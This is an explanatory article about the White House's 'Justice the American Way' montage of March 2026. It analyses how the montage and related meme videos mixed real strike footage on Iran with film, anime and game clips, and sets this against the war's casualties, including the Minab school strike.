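# "Justice the American Way": the White House video that mixed real strikes on Iran with film and game clips, March 2026

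## The first week of the war and the White House's way of posting

"Justice the American Way" is the caption of a 42-second video that the White House posted on the social network X on the evening of 5 March 2026, in the first week of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The video is a supercut, a rapid edit of short clips from many works. It includes scenes from *Iron Man*, *Gladiator*, *Braveheart* and *John Wick*, according to The Times of Israel's report *White House posts montage of movie clips and real strikes on Iran*. It intersperses the clips with real strike footage, which is video that the US military releases to show its weapons hitting targets, usually shot from aircraft or drones.

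The montage was one of a series of official posts that relied on memes. A meme is a recognisable image, clip or phrase that people copy, alter and share online, and it works only on viewers who know the original. Critics complained of the gamification of war, or presenting real combat with the look, scoring or language of a video game. Two weeks into the fighting, Axios acknowledged in *The gamification of war* that the Trump administration had not invented gamification or wartime propaganda, but called the packaging of live combat as social media content a first in the history of American warfare.

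Propaganda is communication meant to shape beliefs, emotions or attention for political ends. It need not be false, and a government can make it from footage of real explosions or funerals. Its reach is easy to overstate. Impressions, a common measure, are the number of times posts appeared on screens, so one person who scrolls past a clip five times adds five impressions. The count also doesn't distinguish viewers who liked the clip from those who hated it.

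### The start of the war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began air strikes across Iran. The US government called its campaign Operation Epic Fury. The opening strikes killed the Supreme Leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). Within hours Iran was firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases.

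Officials emphasized different reasons for the war. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, announcing the operation, presented it as a response to attacks on Americans. He said the United States "did not start this conflict" but would hunt down anyone who killed or threatened its citizens, as Iran had. The Washington Examiner's *White House's bombastic Iran war media blitz breaks from precedent, shocking critics* (2026) quotes this remark and also reports that White House spokesperson Anna Kelly spoke of destroying Iran's ballistic missiles, the factories that make them and its hopes of a nuclear weapon. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, said its orders were to dismantle the Iranian regime's security apparatus. On 4 March, press secretary Karoline Leavitt returned to the theme of punishment, saying that Iran's leaders were paying "in blood" for crimes against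 America, according to *‘They’re toast and they know it’*, a Financial Times analysis reprinted in The Irish Times.

A government can hold all these aims at once, but they imply different wars. A campaign against missile factories has a much clearer end point than one to punish a regime or dismantle the forces that keep it in power. The word "justice" in the montage's caption fits the aim of punishment best.

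By 6 March, six American troops stationed in Kuwait had died. A week later the toll was at least 13, with hundreds injured, according to Axios. Iranian deaths were harder to count because Iran shut down the internet on the first day and kept most foreign journalists out. UN investigators later concluded that two strikes on 28 February alone, one on a school in Minab and one on a sports complex in Lamerd, killed at least 178 civilians, as AP reported in *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

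In June the US and Iran signed a memorandum that aimed to end the war. Later that month they agreed to stop their tit-for-tat attacks and meet again, RFE/RL reported in *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says*. *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (Salem, 2026) reported that in November President Trump still thought renewed US attacks "highly unlikely" if Tehran made progress. But by 7 December, ABC News was reporting that talks had stalled, that the two sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than in the first weeks, and that a US naval blockade of Iranian ports was in place.

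### The school in Minab

The strike in Minab, a southern city near the Strait of Hormuz, was the deadliest reported in the war. AP (2026) reconstructed it from satellite images, video and interviews. Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran, and hundreds of children were probably inside the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school when staff learned that bombs were falling on Tehran. Teachers phoned parents to collect their children early. One father picked up his ten-year-old son and offered a lift to two small relatives, who said their own father was on the way. Ten minutes later he heard the explosions. Several munitions had hit the compound, and the school had collapsed.

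Press reports usually say the school was for girls, though boys also attended, in separate rooms. It stood next to a base of the Revolutionary Guard, the military force that answers to Iran's Supreme Leader, and the building had once belonged to that base. Satellite images show that the wall between them was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel's NPR report, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026).

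The death counts vary, partly because they come from different days and count different things. Doctors at the local hospital estimated that there were at least 108 bodies by that evening and warned that this was probably too low. State media reported about 150 deaths the next day and 168 soon afterwards. In mid-March, Bowman and colleagues wrote that at least 165 civilians had been killed, while The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) put the figure at 175 or more. Axios wrote that 168 children had died, which appears to be a mistake, since 168 was the Iranian figure for everyone killed.

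The firmest count comes from Airwars, a London group that tracks harm in recent conflicts. Its researchers spent months matching names to open sources and, according to AP, identified 157 of the dead: 123 children, none older than 13, and 34 adults, including 26 who worked at the school and five parents. Airwars puts the full toll between 157 and 168. The higher number has nevertheless become a symbol. Iran's footballers wore "#168" pins on their way to the World Cup, Iran's negotiators called their delegation "Minab 168", and later pro-Iranian videos show the children as toy figures. In a March report quoted by AP, Amnesty International accused the Iranian authorities of exploiting the victims' families and the surviving children for propaganda.

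Information about who fired the missile came mostly from unnamed American officials. On 5 March, Reuters was the first to report that military investigators thought US forces were likely responsible. The White House posted the montage the same day. The shared date is not evidence that whoever edited the video had Minab in mind, but the question of who hit the school was already public and unresolved when the White House posted it.

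Trump suggested that Iran or some other country had fired the missile, and called the Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, "very generic". Several military analysts told Bowman and colleagues that no Iranian missile resembled the one in the footage. The United States is the only party to the war that uses Tomahawks. On 11 March, NPR, The Intercept and the New York Times reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), responding to the New York Times report, treated the use of outdated targeting data as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

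Old data could lead to this because a building that was once military stays on a target list as military unless somebody changes the entry. A US official told AP that an analyst had recognised the building as a school as much as seven years earlier, but the finding was not shared widely enough between agencies, and the people who develop targets did not know of it. Hegseth had meanwhile cut the Pentagon office whose work included updating the lists of protected sites. According to the official who spoke to NPR, the cuts left Central Command with one staff member working to reduce civilian casualties.

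The Pentagon did not publish the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike. On 13 July, Stewart and Ali (2026) reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress were pressing for their release. Three days later, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (2026) cited three sources who said that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering a standard intelligence review. By then, Trump had told reporters, "I don't think it was us."

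The most formal finding so far came on 17 September, when a fact-finding mission of independent experts, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022, found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. According to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, they also found that the US had neither updated its targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was a military objective, and struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". The mission considered this recklessness, which is worse than negligence, and classed the attack as indiscriminate.

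It reached a similar conclusion about Lamerd, where Central Command denies launching any strike. The same report accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters. The White House and the State Department rejected the findings about the United States.

It is now hard to doubt that an American missile hit the school, since the officials, the footage and the UN mission all support that conclusion. Outdated data is a plausible explanation, but it relies heavily on anonymous sources, and the Pentagon had released nothing to check it against when the mission reported. Experts found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, but no court has ruled on it.

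### What the White House was already posting

Trump's staff had used the style of a film trailer long before the war. In June 2018, near the end of a summit in Singapore, Trump showed the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un a four-minute video on an iPad. *Donald Trump's unusual North Korea video, explained* (Tobias, 2018) describes it as close to a low-budget film trailer, in which two heroes, Trump and Kim, face a choice between world peace and annihilation. The footage includes sunrises, skylines, missiles, galloping horses and Machu Picchu. Journalists who saw it at the press conference at first took it for North Korean propaganda. The National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff, had made the video. The credits named "Destiny Pictures", but the Los Angeles company of that name had nothing to do with it.

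Governments have used film to influence one another before. The US Information Agency produced videos for policy purposes from 1953 until 1999. In 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, it made one about the allied forces then gathering, hoping Saddam Hussein would back down. Nicholas Cull, a historian of the agency, told Tobias that this video had "an audience of one". The Singapore trailer also had a small audience, Kim and his advisers, and Cull thought only their reaction could show whether it had succeeded.

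Donald Barclay, a librarian who has written a book on propaganda, recognised two propaganda techniques in the trailer. It reduced international relations to the wills of great men, and it presented only two outcomes when many were possible. The 2026 montage's use of film heroes resembles the first technique. But the trailer was meant to coax an adversary into a deal, while the montage was released to the public and celebrated attacks on an adversary.

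The online style of Trump's second term is cruder, and at first its targets were mostly at home. In October 2025, when millions joined the "No Kings" protests against his way of governing, Trump posted an AI-generated video of himself in a crown, flying a fighter jet marked "King Trump" and dumping excrement on the crowds. In February 2026 his account carried a racist clip that showed Barack and Michelle Obama as monkeys. The White House first dismissed the "fake outrage", then blamed a staff member and took the clip down, as The Times of Israel recounts. The retreat shows that the White House could withdraw a post when it judged the damage too great.

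Other departments posted in a similar way. In August 2025 the Department of Homeland Security promoted a detention centre it called the "Speedway Slammer" with an AI picture that used IndyCar imagery. IndyCar, the American motor-racing series, told the Washington Examiner that it had not known of the plan and preferred that the government not use its intellectual property. The administration's campaigns also put children's book characters into violent images. Before the war with Iran began, the administration had already posted videos of US Southern Command's strikes on boats that the command suspected of carrying drugs.

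In the first days of the war, Hegseth spoke in the same tone as the White House's posts. "They're toast and they know it," he said of the Iranians, and later, "we are punching them while they're down, which is exactly how it should be". The senior generals kept to operational detail. The Irish Times observes that earlier administrations also inflated successes and hid losses, though often with more sober propaganda. In defence, a White House official said that social media did not exist when the last big American wars began, and that the tone was no harsher than what the Iranian regime had been saying and doing for nearly half a century.

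Central Command posted a steady stream of images of warplanes and ships in action, including a B-2 stealth bomber in dark, dramatic light and Iranian targets in crosshairs until a strike set them ablaze. Roger Stahl, who studies war propaganda at the University of Georgia, saw a resemblance to *Top Gun* in the backlit jets leaving carrier decks. Until 4 March, the posts resembled entertainment only in their lighting and camera angles. That day, the White House account posted footage of real strikes directly after a scene from the video game *Call of Duty*.

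## The Call of Duty video of 4 March and the other early clips

*Call of Duty* is a series of first-person military shooting games published by Activision, which belongs to Microsoft. On the night of Wednesday 4 March, the White House used the game in a video posted on X and TikTok with the caption "Courtesy of the Red, White & Blue". The video lasts a minute and five seconds, according to Aftermath's *Call Of Duty Enters The White House's Arsenal Of Memes* (2026), and only a short clip at the start shows the game. The rest is real military footage edited to look like a match in progress.

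### Thirty kills without dying

In the game's online matches, a player who dies soon comes back. A killstreak is a reward for killing several opponents without dying. The lesser rewards include an airstrike and a drone that carries a bomb. The White House video opens with a player calling in the most coveted one, Mass Guided Bombs (MGB), which requires 30 kills in a single life.

According to Xfire's *Tactical Nuke returns in Call of Duty*, the MGB doesn't appear in the regular killstreak menu, and the 30 kills must come from the player's own weapons, so bomb drone kills don't count. To use it, the player pulls out a tablet marked "MGB". A ten-second timer runs, missiles hit, and the screen fades to wreckage and the final score, according to MP1st's *Modern Warfare 2 Nuke Confirmed to Be in the Game*. The player's team wins at once, even if it was behind. Players call the MGB "the nuke" because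 in some other games in the series the equivalent reward is a nuclear weapon.

Press reports differ on which game the clip comes from. Courthouse News' *'Not on the bingo card'* named *Modern Warfare II* (2022). Most other outlets named *Modern Warfare III* (2023), which is probably correct. Insider Gaming's *The White House Uses Call of Duty Footage in Iran War Propaganda* identified the setting as a remastered map called "Afghan", and the 2023 game reuses maps from 2009, according to CharlieIntel's *How to get MGB Tactical Nuke Killstreak in Modern Warfare 3*. The reward takes 30 kills in both games, so the clip means the same thing either way.

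That meaning depends on the player never dying, since a team can win an ordinary match while its players die repeatedly. An MGB signals to everyone in the match that one player has killed 30 times without dying and that the fight is over. Neither was true of the war, because American troops had already died when the White House posted the video, and the fighting would go on for months. The dead in the game are all armed opponents who return for the next match, while early reports on the video put the number of Iranians killed at more than 500 (Courthouse News) or more than 1,000 (The Independent's *Anger over White House's Iran war video*).

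The editors may have intended much less than this and simply wanted the biggest strike in the game. Regular players know the rule behind the animation, but anyone else would see only a soldier with a tablet. Kotaku asked the White House about the video for *Trump White House Uses Call of Duty Modern Warfare Kill Streak* but had no answer by publication. "The nuke" was still an odd way to open a video about a war that officials justified partly as keeping Iran from a nuclear weapon.

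### The score, the voice and the caption

After the animation, a plane and two projectiles take off, followed by black-and-white footage of strikes, according to The Daily Beast's *The White House Uses Bonkers New Strategy to Promote Trump's Strikes*. As each bomb hits, "+100" appears on the screen. In the game, players see a number like this when they earn points for a kill. Video Games Chronicle's *Call of Duty co-founder alleges Activision pressured Infinity Ward to make game* reported that the editors also laid other parts of the game's display over the footage, including the minimap, a small map that helps players find their way around.

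The targets included Iranian jets and missile launchers. Every hit earned 100 points, so an empty aircraft would score the same as a vehicle with a crew inside, and the footage doesn't show whether anyone was there. The score, which the editors made up, is the only information the video gives about the result of each strike.

The display also makes it harder to tell the game from the war. ABC News' *White House posts so-called 'hype' videos combining real Iran war footage* (2026) pointed out that nothing in the video marks which footage is real. Aftermath's writer, who covers games for a living, wasn't sure whether the exploding vehicles came from Iran or from *Call of Duty* until the original footage turned up online. The game's developers have worked towards this likeness. Taylor Kurosaki, a narrative director on the series, said in 2019 that it aimed to depict "what the modern battlefield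 looks like". Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, was confused too. The Daily Beast reports that he shared a clip that supposedly showed an American ship shooting down an Iranian plane. It came from *War Thunder*, a game about the Second World War, and Abbott later deleted the post.

During the strike footage, a deep voice says, "We're winning this fight." Coster and Reid, who examined the White House's war videos for Reuters on 7 March 2026, call the speaker a narrator. The Independent identifies the voice as the game's own and reports that it also says "We've taken control". In a match, players hear lines like these as updates on how their side is doing. In the video, they are claims about a war in its fifth day, supported only by footage of explosions.

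The music is an instrumental version of "Bonfire", a 2011 hip-hop track by Childish Gambino, the stage name of the actor and musician Donald Glover. The Independent could not establish whether the White House had permission to use it.

The caption, "Courtesy of the Red, White and Blue", is the title of a song about war that the country singer Toby Keith released after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The song's subtitle is "The Angry American", according to an AP report in The Republic. Anyone who knows the song will read the caption, which doesn't mention missiles or a nuclear programme, as a promise of payback. That fits Hegseth's account of the war as a response to attacks on Americans, although Iran did not carry out the attacks that prompted the song.

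Senior officials were openly pleased with the video. Steven Cheung, the White House communications director, wrote "W's in the chat, boys!", using gamers' shorthand for a win. Kaelen Dorr, a deputy, shared it with the words "Based Department? Yes, I'll hold", a pun on "based", internet slang for being admirably unapologetic. The Independent reports that the State Department, Hegseth and the presidential adviser Stephen Miller also reposted it.

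Trump had previously criticized violent games. In 2012 he tweeted that their glorification of violence was "creating monsters". After mass shootings in El Paso and Dayton in August 2019, he said he wanted to stop or substantially reduce a culture that included "gruesome and grisly video games", according to The Daily Beast.

### Views and removal

The video had more than 36 million views on X by the morning of 5 March, according to TMZ's *White House Uses 'Call of Duty' Footage Promoting Iran Strikes, in Video*. IBTimes UK's *White House Uses Call of Duty 'Killstreak' Footage to Promote Iran Strikes* (2026) later put the figure at more than 48 million, and Coster and Reid reported over 58 million by 7 March. The viewers included critics and gamers who could hardly believe it. Swagg, a *Call of Duty* video maker with more than half a million followers on X, asked, "Did the White House just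 post COD? What timeline is this?"

Landers (2026), in *White House turns to internet memes to promote Iran war*, a PBS report of 19 March, said that the video was eventually taken down after more than 50 million views. She did not say who removed it, why, when, or whether it was removed from X, TikTok or both. Coster and Reid described the video on 7 March without mentioning a removal, so it was probably taken down between then and 19 March.

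A copyright complaint is one possible explanation. In August 2025, X disabled a Department of Homeland Security video that used a Jay-Z song after the copyright owner reported it. Activision or the owners of "Bonfire" could have made a similar report, but there is no evidence that they did. Activision did not respond to Aftermath. The A.V. Club's *White House adds "subtlety" to the casualty list* noted on the first night that Microsoft had not publicly asked the White House to stop.

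The White House could also have deleted the video itself. In December 2025 it deleted a video of immigration arrests set to a Sabrina Carpenter song after the singer called the video "evil and disgusting", according to IBTimes UK's *White House Quietly Deletes ICE Video That Featured Sabrina Carpenter's Song 'Juno'*. mitú's *Artists Keep Calling Out the White House for Using Their Music* (2026) reports that officials also deleted a TikTok of military strikes set to Kesha's "Blow" after 16 million views. The removal of that separate post doesn't explain what happened to the *Call of Duty* video.

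It seems unlikely that the White House had changed its mind about such videos in general. It told Landers that it would keep showing Iranian targets "being destroyed in real time", and she did not report that the montage, which borrowed from many more works, had been removed. This suggests a reason particular to the *Call of Duty* video, such as its music or the game footage, but that is a guess.

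### The posts around it

The White House had posted a plainer clip on TikTok the day before, 3 March. The 38-second clip is captioned "OPERATION EPIC FURY" and set to a track called "Macarena turned". It shows a B-1 bomber on a tarmac, a B-2 flying past clouds, what looks like an F-35C leaving an aircraft carrier, and several explosions. Coster and Reid report that Reuters verified that some of the aircraft images were older stock footage unrelated to the current war. By 7 March the clip had more than 18 million views.

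The finding covers only the aircraft and does not show that the explosions were old or fake. A library shot of a parked bomber does not mislead viewers about what the bomber can do, but the caption named a particular campaign, and viewers could not tell which pictures belonged to it. That week the account posted current strikes, old footage and video game footage, all without labels.

The White House posted more frequently after the *Call of Duty* video. Air Force Times' *Master Chief actor condemns use of character in White House's Iran war* (2026) counted six posts on Friday 6 March that mixed entertainment or sport with the war, though the count includes the montage, which ABC News dates to Thursday night. Such clips are quick to make. Craig Silverman, a researcher who studies digital deception, told Coster and Reid that a White House social media manager could now make something good-looking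 in half an hour.

Several of these posts repeat a catchphrase. In a 14-second clip from 5 March, the cartoon character SpongeBob SquarePants asks, "Wanna see me do it again?" An explosion follows, and he asks again. The caption reads, "Will not stop until the objectives are met. Unrelenting. Unapologetic." By 7 March the clip had more than nine million views across X and TikTok. In another, a green cartoon lizard keeps tapping a glowing screen while a voice repeats the word "lizard", and each tap is followed by images of missile launches. The animation comes from the end credits of *Elio*, a 2025 Pixar film, and was already an online joke about doing the same task over and over.

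The Department of Homeland Security had taken the same approach to immigration in September 2025, when it set footage of enforcement operations to the *Pokémon* theme song under the caption "Gotta Catch 'Em All". When the journalist Alyssa Mercante asked about such posts, a spokesperson said that the department would "reach people where they are with content they can relate to", Kotaku reports. Fans already enjoy the catchphrase, so the editors only have to change what it refers to. The SpongeBob and lizard jokes are both about repetition, which makes a bombing campaign look like something easy that anyone could keep doing all day.

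A clip posted on 6 March uses a wearier catchphrase, from *Grand Theft Auto*, a series of games about criminals. It opens with a character walking down an alley and complaining, with an expletive, "here we go again". Coster and Reid quote Matthew Baum, who studies political communication at Harvard, as saying that Trump campaigned on a promise of American isolationism. A complaint about going through it all again was a strange choice for a president who had made that promise.

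The video then cuts to a real strike on what appears to be a box truck, and the word "wasted" appears in red. ABC News explains this as the game's sign for a kill, but players see it when their own character dies. Few people will have taken the post to mean an American defeat, though the game's usage would allow that reading. Like "+100", the word indicates a result that the footage doesn't show.

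Unlike the *Call of Duty* post, this one listed war aims. In the caption, the White House promised to destroy Iran's missile arsenal and navy and to ensure that it never got a nuclear weapon, and ended with "Locked in". These aims appeared only in the caption, while the video showed a truck blowing up.

"Touchdown", posted the same day, used American football. According to The Daily Wire (2026), it shows players being hit repeatedly and cuts to an explosion at each moment of impact. The caption refers to scoring, although the clips show tackles. A companion video, "Pure American dominance", did the same with baseball, cutting from a batter hitting the ball to an Iranian target blowing up.

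Cutting from the hit to the strike makes the strike look like the result of the hit. The lizard clip has the same effect when a tap on a screen seems to launch a missile, as does the *Call of Duty* video when the player calls in bombs and real weapons take off. A week later the White House used the same edit with *Wii Sports*, a family video game. Roger Stahl told Landers that "there are no human beings" in the White House's strike videos. The strike footage usually ends in a fireball, whereas a sports broadcast would stay on the tackled player and show whether the player gets up.

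## The 42 seconds of "Justice the American Way"

The White House posted the montage on the evening of Thursday 5 March in Washington, about a day after the *Call of Duty* video. Many reports date it to 6 March because of time zones. ABC News reported that the video went up on Thursday night, and an Independent report carried by Newswav gives Thursday evening. The copy embedded in The Daily Wire's *The White House Hype Videos On Its War In Iran* is dated 6 March. If that date follows Universal Time, which was five hours ahead of Washington that week, the White House posted the video after 7 p.m. By then it was Friday morning in Tokyo and the middle of the night in Israel, which would explain why SoraNews24's *Yu-Gi-Oh rights holders address use of anime clip in White House post* (2026) and The Times of Israel both give Friday's date.

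By 19 March the post had more than 64 million views on X, according to Landers. The *Call of Duty* video had come close to that within three days, so the montage did not necessarily spread faster. The total includes people who came to the post to complain about it, and it does not measure how many watched all 42 seconds.

### From Tony Stark to "Flawless Victory"

Accounts of the video agree on its first clip and, with one exception, on its last few seconds, but list the works in between in different orders. It opens with Tony Stark, the billionaire inventor Robert Downey Jr. plays in Marvel's superhero films, saying "Wake up, Daddy's home" to JARVIS, the computer assistant that runs his workshop. The Times of Israel names the film as *Iron Man*, but the line comes from the sequel, *Iron Man 2* (2010). Mark Rutte, the head of NATO, once called Trump "daddy", and The Times of Israel suggests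 that the editors may have had this in mind. Viewers who don't know about Rutte's remark will still understand that a powerful man is back and is switching on his machines.

Clips of leading men follow in quick succession, with strike footage in between. Russell Crowe is Maximus, a Roman general who ends up in the arena, in *Gladiator*. Mel Gibson is the Scottish rebel William Wallace in *Braveheart*, and Tom Cruise is a navy pilot in *Top Gun: Maverick*. Bob Odenkirk appears as Saul Goodman, the crooked lawyer of the television series *Better Call Saul*, and Keanu Reeves as John Wick, a retired assassin. Bryan Cranston plays Walter White, the chemistry teacher who starts making drugs in *Breaking Bad*. The video also includes a moment from *Tropic Thunder*, Ben Stiller's 2008 comedy about actors making a war film. Stiller soon asked the White House to remove the clip.

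Cosmic Book News' *White House Video Uses Superman, Iron Man, Deadpool And More Hollywood Clips* also lists Christopher Reeve's Superman, the wisecracking mercenary Deadpool, Kylo Ren, a villain from the recent *Star Wars* films, and *Halo*, a series of science-fiction shooting games whose hero is an armoured soldier called Master Chief. The White House had posted a meme of Trump as Superman the previous summer, and an AP report carried by Newsday mentions a 2025 drawing of him as Master Chief. That makes the "Daddy" theory a little more plausible, since the account's followers were used to seeing the president as the hero.

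The caption also comes from Superman, whose motto, "Truth, Justice and the American Way", became famous through an early television series and Reeve's 1978 film. The White House had used the whole motto in its Superman meme of Trump, so the editors probably knew they were shortening it. They dropped the words "truth" and "and". In the original, justice and the American way are separate ideals. Without the "and", "the American way" describes how justice is done, which the video illustrates with explosions.

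Defence secretary Pete Hegseth appears briefly in a clip from a real briefing. He says "F-A", and a computer-animated robot from a *Transformers* film finishes the sentence with "time to find out". The Times of Israel identifies the reference as "FAFO", an abbreviation popular in the Trump administration for a crude warning that people who mess around will find out what happens. This threat begins with a real official, whereas elsewhere in the montage a fictional character makes the threat and real footage follows.

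Two clips near the end come from Japanese animation. *Yu-Gi-Oh! official X account denies involvement* (Zotomayor) identifies a close-up of Beerus, a god of destruction from the *Dragon Ball* franchise. The Week's *Why is Trump gamifying the war in Iran?* mentions *Dragon Ball Z*, while Outlook Respawn (2026) names *Dragon Ball Super*. *Super* is more likely, because Beerus is a regular in that series and never appeared in the original *Z* television series.

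The other anime clip comes directly after a strike on an Iranian ship. It is from an English-dubbed episode of *Yu-Gi-Oh! Duel Monsters*, a 2000s series about a boy who settles conflicts through a card game. The boy, Yugi Mutou, voiced by Dan Green, shouts "Now end this!" Complex's *Yu-Gi-Oh! Company Responds to White House Using Anime Clip on Social Media* puts the shout at the beginning of the video, but Newswav, SoraNews24 and Zotomayor put it at the end.

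Then the White House logo flashes up and a voice says "Flawless Victory". The phrase comes from *Mortal Kombat*, a series of fighting games whose announcer says it when the winner has taken no damage. The backing music is a remix of "Techno Syndrome", the *Mortal Kombat* theme.

The reward at the start of the *Call of Duty* video also goes only to a player who has stayed alive. That implied boast was untrue, and so was the montage's claim of a "flawless victory". Tammy Duckworth, a Democratic senator who was wounded in Iraq, wrote on X, "Six Americans are dead", and added, "And you're calling this a flawless victory." Trump was due that weekend to attend the return of the bodies of soldiers killed in Kuwait. In a recorded video on 1 March, he had said that "sadly, there will likely be more" American deaths. When ABC News asked about the videos, Anna Kelly replied that American forces were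 "meeting or surpassing all of their goals". That is a different claim from a flawless victory, because an army can meet every goal and still lose people.

### Threats and explosions

The montage repeatedly cuts from a character who issues a threat, or just looks ready for a fight, to a real explosion. In *Gladiator* and *Braveheart*, the fighting takes up much of the film, and both heroes suffer badly in it and are dead by the end. The editors left out that struggle, so every threat seems to come true within a second or two.

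In the White House's sports videos, a batter's swing leads to an explosion in much the same way, but the batter only wants to hit a ball. Stark and Wick have personalities and intentions, and viewers who like them are on their side before the explosion comes. Military footage has no characters, so the films also give viewers someone to root for when they watch the strikes.

Propaganda scholar Roger Stahl called the White House's output a "sizzle reel" (a short promotional edit) of strike footage. He told Landers that the entertainment clips provide a fantasy that shapes how viewers see the strikes, while the gun-camera footage cleans up the war by leaving out the victims. "There's no suggestion that people are suffering on the other end," Stahl said. The camera is usually too far away to show bodies, so nobody needs to censor them.

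Stahl was talking about the White House videos in general. This montage is full of human faces, but they all belong to the attacking side. It leaves out the films' own enemies, such as the English king Wallace hates in *Braveheart* and the emperor Maximus faces in *Gladiator*, and puts military hardware in their place. Kylo Ren, a villain in his own films, appears among the attackers.

The ship near the end is the clearest example of what the footage omits. Press reports describe it only as an Iranian ship. The best candidate is the frigate IRIS *Dena*, which an American submarine torpedoed off Sri Lanka on 4 March, the day before the White House posted the video. The Pentagon released footage of the torpedo strike, and Janes, a defence publisher, judged the ship in it "highly likely" to be the *Dena*. That the montage shows the same attack is still only an inference. Destroying Iran's navy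 was one of the campaign's aims, so the editors could have used a strike on another vessel.

If the ship is the *Dena*, the shot shows an attack that killed 104 people, including 20 who were missing, and left 32 survivors. The frigate was returning home after taking part in a naval review hosted by India. Hegseth told reporters on 4 March that the warship "thought it was safe in international waters". In the montage, a cartoon boy's shout follows the strike.

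The source of the other strike clips is less certain. The Daily Wire reports that the White House took its clips from videos released by US Central Command. AP wrote only that the imagery was "presumably" from the Iran war. Reuters, which found old stock footage in the TikTok clip of 3 March, reported none in the montage. The strikes are probably real and recent, but the editors gave no dates, places or targets, so viewers can't tell which attack they are seeing or whether it achieved anything beyond the explosion.

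In the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes*, Emerson Brooking, a researcher at the Atlantic Council and co-author of a book on social media and war, says of the White House supercuts, "There is no story in that content." He reads them as a threat to the other side that the United States will do more of this to anyone who does not obey. Hegseth's "F-A" fits that reading well. But Iran had shut down the internet on the first day of the war, so few ordinary Iranians could have seen the video or caught its reference to *Breaking Bad*.

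The White House gave Landers a different explanation, that the video was meant to reach younger audiences and highlight military successes. Both accounts can be true, because the threat to Iran may be part of the entertainment for Americans, who watch their government make it and carry it out.

### Rebels, criminals and a comedy about war films

Some critics thought the editors had misunderstood the clips they used. Mouriquand made the fullest case in the Euronews article *Slopaganda*, arguing that Wallace fights a foreign army occupying his country, that *Tropic Thunder* satirises war, and that Walter White, Saul Goodman and Kylo Ren are "morally bankrupt". Mouriquand added that Downey campaigned for Kamala Harris and that Cranston is an outspoken critic of Trump. The article also found it ironic that several of the stars representing "the American way" are not American.

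The point about nationality is the weakest. Actors often play other nationalities, and Mouriquand is wrong about Gibson, who grew up partly in Australia but was born in New York State. The politics of Downey and Cranston are relevant to whether the White House should have used their faces without asking, but they don't change what Stark or White means to an audience.

The objection about Wallace is stronger. In March 2026 the United States was the foreign attacker, so an Iranian soldier could claim Wallace more easily than an American pilot could. Yet *Braveheart* is also a revenge story. Wallace goes to war after an English official kills his wife, and he later invades England and sacks York. Maximus avenges his family, and John Wick his dog. All three men are avenging a wrong, and Hegseth and Leavitt described what the United States was doing in the same way.

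*Top Gun: Maverick* fits the war even more closely, because its pilots train to bomb an unnamed country's uranium plant. An editor who knew all four films well could have picked them on purpose.

Other choices are harder to defend, and Mouriquand could have gone further. Tony Stark gives up making weapons in *Iron Man*, and in *Iron Man 2*, the source of the opening clip, he refuses to hand his armoured suit to the US government. The emperor in *Gladiator* puts on bloody games to win over the Roman crowd, which is uncomfortably close to what critics accused the White House of doing.

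The *Tropic Thunder* clip led to a separate argument. Stiller objected that "War is not a movie", and the commentator Stephen L. Miller (not the presidential adviser) replied that the film's "main plot is that war is a movie". Miller was half right. The actors in the story run into a real armed gang while they believe they are still filming, and the film makes fun of them for not noticing the difference. The same joke could easily be made about the people who cut the clip into footage of a war.

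A defender of the montage could reply that memes borrow a line or a look without the plot behind it. Press accounts name at least 15 films, series and games that appear on screen. Even if they filled all 42 seconds, with no strikes and no Hegseth, each would average less than three seconds. People use clips like this every day, and nobody assumes that someone who posts Walter White's glare endorses the drug trade. The editors may have wanted only the villains' menace.

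This is a convincing account of how the editors chose their clips, and it makes the charge of ignorance hard to prove. But it is a poor defence of the caption, because anyone who recognises Walter White knows that he is a criminal. About the only thing he has in common with Superman is that both are dangerous to cross, and the White House presented that as justice.

Viewers who know the source can also supply the plot missing from the clips. Zotomayor reports that a *Yu-Gi-Oh!* fan remembered that the scene with Yugi ends with the boy exclaiming, "There is no true victory at the end of hatred." The montage cuts to "Flawless Victory" instead. The editors may have left the line out deliberately, or they may never have watched that far.

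None of this seems to have mattered to people who liked the video. Kevin Sorbo, the actor who played Hercules on television in the 1990s, wrote, "Give whoever did this a raise."

### Whether the montage is slopaganda

Many people online called the montage "slopaganda", according to Mouriquand, who explains the word as a blend of "slop" and "propaganda". Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard, who proposed the term, defined it more narrowly in *Slopaganda* (2025) as "unwanted AI-generated content that is spread in order to manipulate beliefs" for political ends.

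Klincewicz and colleagues wanted a new word, slopaganda, because they thought AI had created a different kind of propaganda. A newspaper looks the same to every reader, whereas a language model can write a different version for each town or person. They also argued that slopaganda exceeds older propaganda by orders of magnitude in scale, scope and speed. Little of this applies to the montage, because the White House made one 42-second video and showed it to everyone.

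Alfano and Klincewicz returned to the subject in April 2026, in an essay for The Conversation that Interaksyon also published as *Slopaganda wars*. This time they defined propaganda to include attempts to manipulate emotions, attention and memory as well as beliefs. The broader definition suits the montage better, because the video makes almost no claims that a viewer could believe or disbelieve, though "Flawless Victory" comes close. Most of the video attaches viewers' existing feelings about Stark or Maverick to air strikes.

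Klincewicz and colleagues also count true information as propaganda when someone selects it to steer attention. Footage of successful strikes, with no failures and no dead, fits that definition. The montage is therefore propaganda by any of these accounts, whether or not every clip is genuine.

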